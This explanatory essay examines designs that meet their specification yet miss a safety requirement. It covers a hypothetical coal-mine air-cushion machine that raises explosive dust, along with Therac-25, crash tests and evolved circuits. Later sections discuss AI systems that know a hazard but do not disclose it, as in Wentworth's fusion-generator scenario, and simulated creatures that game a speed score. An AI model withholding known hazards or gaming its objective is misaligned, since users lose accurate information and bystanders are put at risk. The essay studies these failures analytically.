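About one cubic metre of methane, mixed with air, was enough to set off a self-sustaining dust explosion in NIOSH's experimental mine at Lake Lynn. The researchers had made this easy by placing pure coal dust on shelves near the roof. In one of the tests that Harris and Sapko analyse, the wind reached about 176 m/s less than a second after ignition. Across their tests, the blast stripped an average of only 1.8 mm from the dust on the floor. The floating machine's jets are nearly as fast as that wind at the edge of the cushion, so the machine can lift the dust before anything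 has ignited.

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators concluded that a small amount of methane had probably ignited at the longwall shearer, a machine that cuts back and forth along a wide coal face. Its cutting picks were worn and some of its water sprays were missing. The company had also let coal dust build up without adding enough rock dust to make it inert, and the coal dust carried the explosion through the mine.

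Upper Big Branch shows that a small ignition at a cutting machine can kill people far away if there is enough dust in between. It is not an example of a constraint omitted from a design, because the shearer was an ordinary type of machine and the investigators blamed the way the company ran the mine.

### The other hazards

Besides the risk of an explosion, miners would breathe the dust every day. Amoah, Zaid and colleagues (2025), in *Smart sensors, smart calibration*, give the US limit for respirable coal dust as 1.5 mg/m³ averaged over a shift. Respirable dust is fine enough to reach deep into the lungs. If only 1% of the illustrative cloud were that fine, it would still contain 500 mg/m³ of respirable dust, and a miner standing in it would inhale a full shift's allowance in under a minute and a half. Long exposure causes black lung disease, which affects about 11% of long-serving US coal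 miners.

Much gentler air movements already raise dust. Shankar and Ramani (1996) found in *Effect of Air Velocity and Walking on the Re-Entrainment of Dust* that airflow and footsteps put settled dust back into the air. In one test, the dust concentration rose from 0.05 to 1.53 mg/m³. According to Jay Colinet, a NIOSH dust researcher quoted in International Coal News, some mines had raised the air speed at the coal face to about 8 m/s to dilute methane, and their operators worried that the air was lifting more dust than it diluted.

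The cushion fan could also interfere with the ventilation that keeps methane levels low. The fan may help by stirring the air near the face and breaking up pockets of gas. But if it draws in air that has already passed the face, it only recirculates the methane. Kissell's handbook describes a tunnel in which two ducts, each moving about 2.4 m³/s, push air in opposite directions and leave a stagnant zone between them where gas can collect. The floating machine's fan moves slightly more air than either duct, and it moves with the machine.

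The fan could also ignite the mixture. It warms the air by only about 12 °C, which is harmless, but a failing bearing can get much hotter. Kissell cites laboratory tests in which layers of coal dust ignited at as low as 160 °C, whereas a hot surface must reach at least 630 °C to ignite methane directly. Dust that settles on a hot fan housing could therefore smoulder and then ignite the gas.

When light alloys strike rusty steel, the sparks can ignite methane, so MSHA allows no more than 0.5% magnesium in aluminium fan blades. Magnesium is lighter than aluminium, and a lighter machine needs less cushion pressure, so a system that minimises travel energy may choose magnesium unless the specification forbids it.

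Static electricity is a less certain danger. Dust blowing past a rubber skirt can build up a charge, and mine rules require precautions against static on parts such as belts. But Kissell says static hasn't been a common cause of methane explosions underground, possibly because the air there is humid. Coal dust is much harder to ignite than methane, so a small spark would be more likely to ignite the gas.

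Two of the hazards come from the machine's motion rather than from dust. On a slope of 1 in 20, a wheeled machine with a resistance coefficient of 0.1 stays where it is, because the resistance is twice the pull of the slope. The 20-tonne floating machine starts to slide and reaches about 3 m/s after 10 m. If the power fails while it is travelling at 2.5 m/s, the cushion collapses and the machine skids to a halt in about 0.6 m, which could easily throw a standing operator off balance.

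The skid also undermines a standard safeguard. For gassy tunnels, Kissell's handbook recommends equipment that shuts off automatically when the gas concentration gets too high. On this machine, the shut-off would scrape steel along rock, which can make sparks, when the gas concentration is already too high and the machine has just raised a cloud of dust.

### What the mine rules require

NIOSH's *Coal Mine Explosion Prevention* lists controls that mines need in combination, including ventilation, frequent methane monitoring, less accumulated coal dust and fewer ignition sources. The floating machine could weaken most of them at once.

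The main defence against dust explosions is rock dust, usually crushed limestone, which miners spread over the floor, walls and roof. When a blast lifts it with the coal dust, it absorbs heat and puts out the flame. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of incombustible content of rock dust*, as it stood in early 2026, requires the combined dust to be at least 80% incombustible. The requirement rises by 0.4 percentage points for every 0.1% of methane in the air. Not counting the ash and moisture in the coal, the 100 g of coal dust on each square metre of floor needs 400 g of rock dust, or 525 g if the air contains 1% methane.

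Until 2010, the rule required only 65% incombustible material in intake airways, the passages that bring in fresh air. *Recommendations for a New Rock Dusting Standard to Prevent Coal Dust Explosions* (Cashdollar, Sapko and colleagues, 2010) explains that this figure came from tests on dust of the size that surveyors had found in mines in the 1920s. Later machines ground the coal more finely, and fine dust explodes more readily. When the researchers repeated the tests with dust typical of the finest in modern mines, they needed 76.4% incombustible material to stop an explosion, and they recommended a standard of 80%.

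The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Maintenance of Incombustible Content of Rock Dust in Underground Coal Mines* (2011) made the higher figure permanent, replacing an emergency standard that the agency had issued five months after Upper Big Branch. So for decades, mines could follow a safety rule that suited the dust from older machines but not the dust from their own. Other countries have set different limits. For example, Cashdollar and colleagues report that Queensland requires 85% within 200 m of the coal face.

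The floating machine could make the 80% rule ineffective without removing any rock dust. Harris and Sapko estimate that air lifts coal dust at 4.0 m/s and rock dust at 5.1 m/s. The jets would lift both near the cushion, but only coal dust further out, where the air has slowed to between those speeds. Coal is also about half as dense as limestone, so its dust would probably settle later and end up on top.

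A layer of pure coal dust only 0.12 mm thick can carry an explosion across a floor that otherwise meets the rule. If the illustrative cloud settled again, it would form a layer 0.2 mm thick. An inspector might miss it, because the procedure MSHA used in 2008 allowed samples up to an inch deep, and the coal layer would make up less than 1% of an inch-deep sample of rock dust. World Coal's *Coal dust* recommends feeding rock dust continuously into the air leaving the working area, so that it mixes with the coal dust before either settles.

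Rules for machinery cover some of the other hazards. In coal mines, electrical equipment that MSHA permits in gassy areas must have no surface hotter than 150 °C, just below the temperature at which dust layers can ignite. CDC's *Mining Fires and Explosions* explains that mines must also mount methane monitors on their machines that give a warning at 1% methane.

Adding "comply with mining law" to the specification would therefore help, but perhaps only a little. The rock dust rule applies to the mine, not to how a machine moves. The mine's operator has to keep the floor at 80%, and if a new machine makes that harder, the operator has to spread more rock dust. The machine's travel energy doesn't include this extra work. The system can check a design against the rule only if the simulator includes a dusty floor and someone turns the rule into a test on it.

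Regulators also write most rules after seeing a hazard. The National Research Council's *Evolutionary and Revolutionary Technologies for Mining* (2002) warned that health hazards from new mining technology may not be immediately apparent, and that designers of automated equipment don't know the exact operating conditions because geology varies so much.

### A patch that moves the dust

Suppose somebody notices the dust during a trial and adds one requirement to the specification, that respirable dust at the operator's seat not exceed 1.5 mg/m³. The system runs again and returns a design with the skirt sealed at the front and sides, so all the air leaves at the back.

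The rear edge is 4 m long, so the same flow needs a gap of 9 mm there. The jet's speed depends only on the cushion pressure, which hasn't changed, so the air still leaves at 128 m/s. The fan's power and the score also stay the same. At 2.5 m/s, the machine passes over 10 m² of floor every second and can lift a kilogram of coal dust from it. The operator now sits in clean air ahead of the dust cloud, but anyone working downwind breathes the dust, and the explosion hazard is no smaller than before.

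An enclosed cab would also satisfy the new line. Schafrik (2024), a mining engineer at the University of Kentucky, told a US Senate subcommittee that in many mines enclosed cabs are the best way to keep workers away from dust. A cab helps protect the operator's lungs, but it doesn't protect anyone outside it or make the dust cloud less explosive.

Schafrik also described a real case in which dust control improved by one measure and got worse by another. Many coal cutting machines have a scrubber, a fan that pulls dusty air through a wet screen to clean it. The screens clog, so his team designed one that cleans itself. At one mine, they compared seven cuts with the new screen and six with the old type. The new screen let 11% more air through when it was loaded with dust, and the operator could see better, but instruments downwind measured 53% more dust.

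Schafrik suspects that the new screen catches water that a later part of the scrubber needs, although his team was still investigating when he testified. Thirteen cuts at one mine are limited evidence about the screen. The team found the problem because they had put instruments downwind. The screen would have looked like a success if they had judged it only by airflow and the operator's view.

A limit on dust throughout the roadway would be a better patch for the floating machine, but it would need a margin for methane. If the limit were 60 g/m³, the system might design a machine that raises dust to 59 g/m³, much as the stent design was just inside its diameter limit. By Cashdollar and Sapko's rule, 1% methane in the air lowers the explosive limit from 60 to 48 g/m³, so that machine could still fill the roadway with an explosive mixture. Guide-word analysis, in which engineers go through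 prompts such as "more" and "reverse" for each flow in a machine, might have led them to consider the air under the skirt before anyone wrote the first patch.

### Wet mines and mines without coal

The same machine may raise hardly any dust in a wet coal mine. eCFR's *Incombustible content*, a section of the federal rules as they stood in June 2026, counts moisture towards the 80%. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) considers dust "too wet" to need rock dusting if water comes out when someone squeezes a ball of it by hand.

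A damp floor is less reassuring than a soaked one. Harris and Sapko point out that rock dust readily absorbs moisture from the ground and cakes when it dries, while coal dust lying on top is very hard to wet and stays loose. An explosion can then lift the coal dust and leave the rock dust behind. The cushion's fast, slightly warmed air could make this worse by drying the surface over repeated passes.

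Limestone dust can't burn, and coal miners spread much the same material to prevent explosions. Leaving out the constraint on explosive dust would therefore do no harm in a limestone mine, although the machine would still blow dust into people's lungs and slide down slopes. A company that tried the machine there first could run it for a year without a fire and learn nothing about its fire risk in a coal mine.

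Mining something other than coal doesn't always remove the explosion hazard. In *Experimental mine and laboratory dust explosion research at NIOSH*, Sapko, Weiss and colleagues report tests of other combustible mine dusts, including gilsonite, a natural asphalt. Methane also occurs in mines that produce salt, potash, copper and gold. Kissell's handbook describes a gas explosion that killed 18 miners at the Cane Creek potash mine in Utah in 1963, and another that killed five at the Belle Isle salt mine in Louisiana in 1979. Neither mine was officially classed as gassy, because the methane in its general air had not reached 0.25%, the threshold at the time.

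## Real designs that met their specification and missed a requirement

The floating mining machine is hypothetical, but automated systems have produced real designs that scored well and lacked something their users needed. When a design misses a written requirement, the system has failed to follow its instructions, and a better search or a better model may fix the problem. But if nobody wrote the requirement down, the specification is at fault, and a better search can even make the problem worse. Published test scores mostly count failures to meet written requirements, so they are of little use for finding requirements that were left out.

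### Evolved circuits and creatures

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The chip was a grid of small logic cells that software could rewire, and the search could use a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring of each candidate circuit.

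The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 millisecond and every 0.1 milliseconds. A candidate's score was essentially the difference between its average output voltage for one tone and for the other. The search kept 50 candidates at a time, spent about five seconds testing each one, and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

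The final circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, and it needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. He suspected that these cells affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would normally avoid such effects, but the specification didn't rule them out.

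The specification also didn't require the circuit to work at other temperatures or on other parts of the chip. During the search, the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C. When Thompson warmed it to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

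In the 1997 paper, Thompson tested the circuit on only one chip. He raised the possibility that it would fail on a second, which popular accounts often report as something that happened. The dependence was fairly easy to reduce. Another candidate from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations made it perfect. He planned to test future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the score would include the missing requirement.

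Thompson had caught a different fault much earlier. A simpler version of the scoring formula gave such high scores to circuits that just copied the input to the output that the search got stuck on them. This fault was easy to notice because those circuits didn't do the job. The final circuit worked, so he had to change the conditions to find out what it lacked.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprises of this sort from researchers who breed designs or programs in software. In one example from 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures and scored them on how fast they moved, hoping they would evolve legs or a snake-like wriggle. Some instead grew tall and rigid and then fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

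The unwritten requirement was that a creature should keep moving under its own power. This case is closer to specification gaming than to the floating machine, because a creature that falls over doesn't do what Sims wanted at all. The collection can't be used to estimate how common such results are either, because its organisers picked the stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", and they say researchers usually treat these episodes as a nuisance, fix them and never publish them.

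### Structures that buckle, jam or can't be made

Topology optimisation has moved further into practice. Winn, in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*, mentions parts for ultralight aircraft and Formula 1 cars. The method usually minimises compliance, a measure of how much a structure gives under its load. A structure with low compliance is stiff, but its slender parts may still buckle, or suddenly bend sideways under compression.

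The formulas for a single strut show why the score misses this. For a flat strut of length L and thickness t, made of a material with stiffness E, each unit of width has

resistance to shortening = Et/L

buckling load = π²Et³/(12L²)

if the ends are free to pivot. Suppose the software replaces the strut with two struts half as thick. Together they resist shortening exactly as well as before and use the same amount of material, so the score doesn't change. But each thin strut buckles at an eighth of the original load, so the pair can carry only a quarter of it.

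Ha, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures*, tried to correct for a missing requirement with a person's help. They specified the stiffest L-shaped bracket that fills 20% of the available space, but didn't mention buckling. After 50 rounds of optimisation, the program paused and a machine-learning model marked the longest strut. A user adjusted the marked region and raised the minimum thickness inside it from 4 units to 12. The program then finished the design with the new limit.

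A separate simulation showed that the longest strut, which was in compression, had buckled first. After the edit, the bracket buckled in a different way and at a 39% higher load. The whole process took 344 seconds, versus 329 for the conventional method.

The improvement depended on the user, because the model had only learned to find long struts in automatically labelled examples. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't improve a design by itself, since it changes neither the objective nor the constraints, and they leave a proper study with users to future work. The 39% figure comes from one bracket and is measured against the layout at the pause, not a finished conventional design. Even so, the bracket is a good example of a weakness that an engineer might spot by eye but that doesn't show up in the stiffness score.

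In a second example, the optimiser joined six members at one point, two of them only 20.4 degrees apart. Such a joint can be awkward to manufacture. After a similar edit, five members met there and the smallest angle between them was 40.9 degrees. According to Winn, some optimised designs bring eight or more beams together at a single point.

A design can also miss a requirement about how it moves. *Exploring Feasible Design Spaces for Heterogeneous Constraints* (Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi, 2019) describes an optimiser searching for car bonnet latches that were as stiff and light as possible. A real latch also has to turn by 20 degrees without leaving the space set aside for it, but this optimiser couldn't take movement into account. Every latch it produced, from the light ones to the stiff ones, left that space when it turned.

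Trimming the latches afterwards didn't help, because it cut through load-bearing material. The method that worked first removed everything that would block the turn, then optimised what remained. Mirzendehdel and colleagues knew about the movement from the start and deliberately produced the failure to make a point about method. Engineers often generate many designs and later test them for requirements the optimisation left out, but in this case none of the designs was acceptable.

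Learned design models can have the same problem. The review *Research Progress on Additively Manufactured Porous Structures of Nickel-Based Superalloys* discusses a neural network that proposes lattices with a requested stiffness. The network came within 5% of its targets. But its training rewarded only matching the stiffness, so the reviewers warn that it may propose struts thinner than about 0.1 mm, which the printing process can't make, or lattices that would yield under the intended load. They don't report how often either happens.

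A specification can also leave out a basic fact about the job. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, took 36 topology optimisation problems from research papers that described the loads, supports or dimensions incompletely. They listed the plausible readings of each description, 134 in all, and computed a design for each reading. In 26 of the 36 problems, the design for the most obvious reading failed under at least one other, meaning its compliance was more than 5% above that of the best design they found for that other reading.

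The optimiser's score does not show this. In a toy problem, Yang and Wang divide a fixed amount of material between two springs. The ideal design for any split of the load has a compliance of exactly 1. If the engineer assumes equal forces but one spring carries 16 times as much force as the other, the optimiser's score is still 1, while the actual compliance is 3.29.

Yang and Wang then treated each of the 134 readings in turn as the one the problem's author had meant, and simulated the author's answers. Over all 134 cases, asking about every open detail took 188 questions, not counting some that they always asked. With their method, they asked only if no computed design was good enough under every remaining reading, which took 105 questions. The method can't help with a possibility that nobody has listed. They also stress that their test concerns stiffness and isn't a safety assessment.

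One of their observations does matter for safety. If a structure carries a single load, reversing that load changes neither the compliance nor the best layout. In a real structure, however, the reversal puts every stretched member into compression, where it can buckle. Because the compliance stays the same, a check based on it would never prompt anyone to ask which way the load acts, a question Yang and Wang made compulsory.

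### Generative models that copy valid designs

Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, measured how often generative models break the constraints that their training examples meet. They trained a standard model on valid designs for 12 engineering tasks, asked it for new ones and checked these against the constraints. Six of the tasks give an idea of the range:

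| Task | New designs that broke a constraint |
|---|---|
| Ship hull | 94.0% |
| Heat exchanger | 5.4% |
| Car chassis in a crash | 4.8% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.8% |
| Pressure vessel | 1.3% |
| Gearbox | 0.3% |

The hull model was trained on about 30,000 valid hulls, yet only about 6% of the hulls it generated were valid. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that invalid designs often lie very close to valid ones. A model trained only on valid examples has to estimate the boundary between them, and a small error is enough to make a new design invalid.

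Training on more valid examples may not reduce failures much. In one simplified test problem, the failure rate stayed about the same with sixteen times as many valid examples, going from 10.7% to 11.9%. In another, four times as many cut the rate from 6.0% to 3.2%, but a further fourfold increase didn't lower it any more. Adding invalid examples to the training worked better on most tasks, and cut the failure rate for car chassis to as low as 1.9%.

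The chassis task is the closest to an omitted safety constraint, because its limits come from crash testing. At a failure rate of 4.8%, a company that takes ten such designs without checking them has about a 39% chance of getting at least one that breaks a limit. If the company then keeps only the lightest, the chance that it breaks a limit could be higher than 4.8%, since a chassis may be light because it breaks a crash limit. In the MIT bicycle study, a model rewarded for performance similarly produced some frames whose parts overlapped.

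In both studies, the researchers knew the constraints and checked for them, so they could count the failures. A company that has never thought of a constraint can't check for it.

### Language models and engineering rules

In tests by Son et al. and Zhang et al., language-model agents often failed to meet written requirements. The scores don't show whether an agent would add a requirement missing from the brief.

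Autodesk Research, the research arm of a design software company, and three universities have developed tests that address the question a little more directly. *Safer by Design* (Grandi, 2025) describes one of them, DesignQA, which has 1,451 questions about the 2024 rules of Formula SAE, a competition in which students build racing cars. For some questions, the model has to find a rule; for others, it has to judge from a drawing or a simulation result whether a part breaks one.

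In the early results, models were reasonably good at finding explicit rules and did worse when they had to combine several rules or apply an implicit constraint. Grandi gives no scores for this pattern, and language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the size of the gap today is unclear. An implicit constraint is easier to apply than one the rulebook omits, because the model has at least read the text that implies it.

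For another test, on choosing materials, the researchers collected more than 10,000 survey responses from design professionals and compared them with the models' answers to the same questions. The models usually suggested materials that would work, but they favoured exotic ones such as titanium and composites, even for products that have to be cheap or made in large numbers. Human designers seem to consider price and manufacture routinely. This is probably the best evidence here of language models missing something that professionals would supply themselves, although an overly expensive material is unlikely to injure anyone.

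In a third test, models predict the hazards of recalled consumer products from photographs. Grandi reports strong agreement with the recorded hazards, along with some limitations, so the models' trouble with implicit rules may not come from ignorance of what hurts people.

A benchmark can check only the requirements its makers thought of. Researchers could still measure omissions fairly directly by deleting a known safety requirement from a brief and counting how many of the resulting designs meet it anyway. None of these tests does that. The closest is the stent experiment, in which a fuller simulation showed that one redesign was harder to crimp.

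### Injuries

None of these studies reports an injury from an automatically designed machine. Most of the designs were never built, and Thompson's circuit only sorted tones in a laboratory. The missing requirements mostly concerned performance, cost or manufacture. The car chassis are an exception, since crash limits exist to protect people, but those designs were only sets of numbers.

A lack of reported accidents is weak evidence that automated design is safe. Engineers already put optimised parts into aircraft and racing cars, and an accident report about a broken bracket may not mention the software used to design it. People also tend to check and change such parts before they are used. Ha and colleagues cite interviews with practising designers, one of whom thought parts of an optimised design looked too thin and thickened them by hand. If few people have been hurt, this kind of suspicion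 may be a large part of the reason, and it could fade as people come to trust the software.

Evidence that a missing safeguard can kill people comes from machines that humans designed.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), that could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. For X-rays, a turntable moved a metal target into place, and the machine fired a far more powerful electron beam at it. If the powerful beam came on while the target was out of place, it hit the patient directly.

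The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this, whatever the software did. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six people massive radiation overdoses, and at least three of them died from their injuries.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes overdoses from a radiation therapy machine. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed the correction because it was made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads of radiation. The actual dose was later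 estimated at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. Students at a teaching centre in Chicago had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers on a Therac-20 by typing in unusual sequences, and after the Texas accidents a physicist there traced this to the fault. Nobody was overdosed, because hardware interlocks shut the beam off. The Therac-25 lacked those interlocks, and the same fault killed patients.

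AECL knew the beam could be dangerous and expected the software to keep patients safe, but it didn't require the new design to protect them if the software went wrong. The company's 1983 safety analysis didn't expose the gap, since it apparently considered only hardware failures when estimating the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy or mode. The Therac-20's most important protection was in its hardware, so anyone who looked only at its software for what kept patients safe would have missed it. After the accidents, AECL added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

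An automated system that redesigned the Therac-20 for lower cost could easily remove the interlocks too. They add parts and do nothing during a normal treatment, so a simulation that assumed the machine's software was perfect would show no benefit from them.

### Cars built for one side of a crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, introduced a demanding crash test in 2012. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. Carmakers changed their designs to do well in the test, and many models soon earned the top rating, "good".

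In 2016, the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a "good" rating for the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned that rating for the passenger. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed about 33 cm further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened. In the Nissan Rogue, the difference was about 25 cm, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

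The carmakers had met the written target, which covered only the driver's side. Buyers would surely have said they wanted their passengers protected too, if anyone had asked. The IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more models quickly, so the gap wasn't purely an oversight. That advice was reasonable, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. The sample was small, and the evidence comes from crash-test dummies rather than injured people.

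The IIHS also found visibly stronger structures on the driver's side of the RAV4 and the Rogue. Other models looked the same on both sides but still protected the passenger less well, which the IIHS could discover only by crash-testing the passenger's side. The following year, it began to publish ratings for that side as well.

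## Hazards the system knows about but does not mention

The IIHS had to crash more cars to find out how badly some of them protected passengers. Sometimes no new test is needed, because the design system already has the information and would output it if asked. A language model that designs a coal cutter has probably been trained on accounts of dust explosions, but its design may still not mention dust.

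### Ignorance and non-disclosure

A design system is ignorant of a hazard if it lacks the information to name it. If it would name the hazard when asked directly but returns the design without a warning, the problem is non-disclosure. The user is equally badly off either way, but the remedies differ. An ignorant system needs more information, such as from a simulator that includes dust. To fix non-disclosure, someone has to ask the system about hazards or set it up to report them unprompted.

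Asking a model "Could this machine cause a dust explosion?" does not show whether it had already recognized the danger, because the hazard is already in the question. The model may know that dust can explode, and say so when asked, even if it had never connected dust with a fan that blows air across the floor of a coal mine.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth published the post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* in 2022. A commenter called leogao distinguishes an AI that realises its plan has a harmful side effect but doesn't care from one that doesn't realise it. Neither case involves deceit. Getting the AI to report what it knows helps only in the first case. The commenter had human extinction in mind, but the distinction applies equally to a mining machine.

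### The fusion generator scenario

Wentworth had described a case of non-disclosure two years earlier, in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. It goes as follows:

1. A user asks a future language model, "GPT-N", for a cheap, simple fusion generator that someone could build in a garage.
2. The design works exactly as advertised.
3. The user never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.
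4. The model would have answered yes, but nobody asked, so it has no reason to mention it.
5. The user shares the plans online, where nobody can take them back, and eventually other people discover the dangerous use.

In these cases, the user means well and the model does what the user asked. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. He compares such a system to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. Relying on the operator is usually good enough for a saw, because the danger is obvious. But much of the value of powerful AI lies in problems too complicated for people, where they are least likely to see the danger.

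He would therefore rather have the system's designers deal with a hazard once than have every user deal with it every time. Some table saws, for example, stop when skin touches the blade. If users missed an important question in 1% of designs, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% over 100 designs and about 95% over 300.

One reader objected that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people learn how accidents happen, and could keep falling towards zero. If the 1% chance of missing a question shrank by a twentieth with each new design, the chance of ever missing one would be only about 18%. But people would have to learn something from almost every design, and in the fusion scenario a single miss is enough to cause a disaster.

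The premise that the model has no reason to mention the danger fits a pure text predictor best. Another reader pointed out that such a model might even tend to leave the danger out. If 99% of the people who invented a generator like this saw the danger and kept quiet, the published articles would come from the 1% who missed it, and a model that predicts articles would write one like theirs. Companies now also train their models to be helpful and avoid harm, so a current model might well volunteer a warning, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

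### Asking a better question

A user who hasn't thought of bombs could still ask the model whether sharing the plans is a good idea. A commenter called Buck similarly suggested asking, for any plan an AI proposes, whether people will be happy with the outcome.

Wentworth's first answer was that nobody would ask, since he thinks organisations of more than ten people are dysfunctional by default. Two commenters disagreed, and his answer seems too pessimistic about companies that already pay for safety reviews. His better answer was that the question leaves out effects that people won't notice but would be unhappy about if they did. A mining company could be happy with its cheap coal for a year while dust built up in the roadways. He also doubted that anyone knew how to train a system to answer such a question from its own model of the world, instead of giving a merely plausible reply.

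The most serious difficulty is that the user may be unable to check the answer. A reader raised this problem in a discussion of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, also by Wentworth. If the system says the design can't become a bomb and gives its reasons, asking the right question doesn't help a user who can't evaluate those reasons. Wentworth agreed.

The system could leave out a hazard of the floating machine without saying anything false. Suppose an engineer asks whether the machine's dust cloud could explode, and the system correctly answers that the dust concentration is below the minimum at which coal dust exploded in an experimental mine. Only an engineer who already knows that methane lowers this minimum would notice that the answer is incomplete.

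The system could also propose the questions itself. The user would then have to judge whether the list was complete, which requires the knowledge the user lacked. Wentworth adds that training tends to produce whatever answers raters score highly, and that one round of bad advice could do damage that later rounds cannot repair.

These objections are much stronger against reassurances than against warnings. An engineer who has forgotten about dust needs only one line that mentions it, and can then look up the limits in published rules. If the system's list leaves dust out, the engineer is no worse off, unless the list persuades them to stop looking. Asking the system for hazards is therefore clearly worthwhile for a coal cutter, but less useful for a machine that nobody understands well enough to check the answers.

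William_S, another commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post, asked why a system that can't say whether people will be happy with a generator should be able to design one that works. Ramana Kumar replied that success at building things is easy to measure, unlike people's happiness with the outcome.

William_S then suggested rewarding a system for criticism that makes people unhappy with a plan's outcome. He saw that the system might also learn to talk people out of good plans, but he thought this was a hard problem that researchers might be able to solve. A mining company could try a crude version of the method today by having one model criticize another's design and an engineer judge the criticisms.

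### Trained inventors and informed users

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the fusion story needed an AI, since a human inventor could work on a generator for years and never ask the question either. Wentworth more or less agreed that it didn't. Byrnes thought ordinary measures could reduce the problem, such as mandatory courses that teach inventors to look for unexpected consequences, including by using red teams to find ways a plan could go wrong. He didn't expect this to solve the problem completely, but he didn't expect any AI to either, because an AI can also overlook things.

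Wentworth answered that a system's ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with its ability to build things. If a machine is far beyond what people can reason about, a course won't equip them to judge it.

Byrnes's argument is more convincing in the case of the floating machine. Surveyors were already sampling coal dust in American mines in the 1920s, and an inventor trained to consult outsiders would probably hear about the dust from the first mining engineer they asked. Wentworth's argument is stronger for machines that depend on new physics or have effects that no engineer has dealt with before.

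A reader of the fusion post proposed a different rule, under which a system helps only when it believes the user wants the result and understands its implications in enough detail. In the fusion case, the system would keep talking to the user until they clearly understood and approved of the consequences for society. The reader preferred this to a system that infers people's values and acts on them, because such a system could get the values slightly wrong, become overconfident or manipulate the user.

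The rule directly addresses non-disclosure, because a system must mention a hazard to establish that the user understands it. It doesn't help when the system itself is unaware of a hazard, since the system can explain only the implications it has worked out. The rule could also protect the user but not the people exposed to the hazard. For example, a mine owner may fully understand and accept the dust that miners downwind have to breathe.

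### What a system could say about the mining machine

A numerical optimiser that designed the floating machine would be a clear case of ignorance. It handles a list of numbers, such as cushion area, gap and fan power, and nobody can ask it about dust. Its output contains a clue, because the cushion pressure determines how fast the air escapes, but an engineer or another program would have to connect that speed with the coal on the floor.

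A language model trained on the US mine safety rules could list the limits on methane, settled dust and magnesium in fan blades without any calculation. The most important warning is harder to produce because the rock dust rule doesn't mention air cushions. The model would have to infer that fast air near the floor could lift dust into the air, where it could explode.

The system would also have to know that the machine is for a coal mine. In the stent experiment, the model's suggestions became much worse when the researchers removed the physics and left only the numbers. A brief that consists of variables and a cost formula could likewise leave the system unaware of the mine. The company can prevent this by adding a sentence about where the machine will work.

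The combined hazard of dust and methane is especially easy to miss, because the mixture can explode even when each is below its own limit. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five language models on a similar problem. The models were nearly perfect when a single reading exceeded its limit. But in 20 scenarios where several readings were high and each stayed below its limit, they rarely or never gave a precautionary warning.

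The models were reading sensor data, not assessing designs, at least one of them is now fairly old, and experts have yet to confirm part of the answer key. Still, the benchmark's suggested remedies include a simple one, which is to calculate an index that adds the hazards up. By the rule of thumb for coal dust and methane, the index would be

c/L + m/5,

where c is the dust concentration, L is the limit for dust alone and m is the percentage of methane. The mixture becomes explosive at about 1. For the floating machine in air with 1% methane, the index is 50/60 + 1/5 ≈ 1.03. A few lines of ordinary code could calculate this and print the warning, whether or not the language model thought of it.

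### Do models warn without being asked?

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, come closest to testing whether a model doesn't know about a hazard or knows but doesn't mention it. They wrote 416 everyday scenarios, 288 as text logs and 128 as images, each leading up to an accident such as a fire or food poisoning. They instructed each model to act as a reminder assistant, but no user asked it anything. They tested 36 models and ran each scenario 16 times.

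Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, identified the risk in 71% of attempts on the images and 64% on the text. It was inconsistent, catching only 55% of the image risks and 45% of the text risks in every one of the 16 runs.

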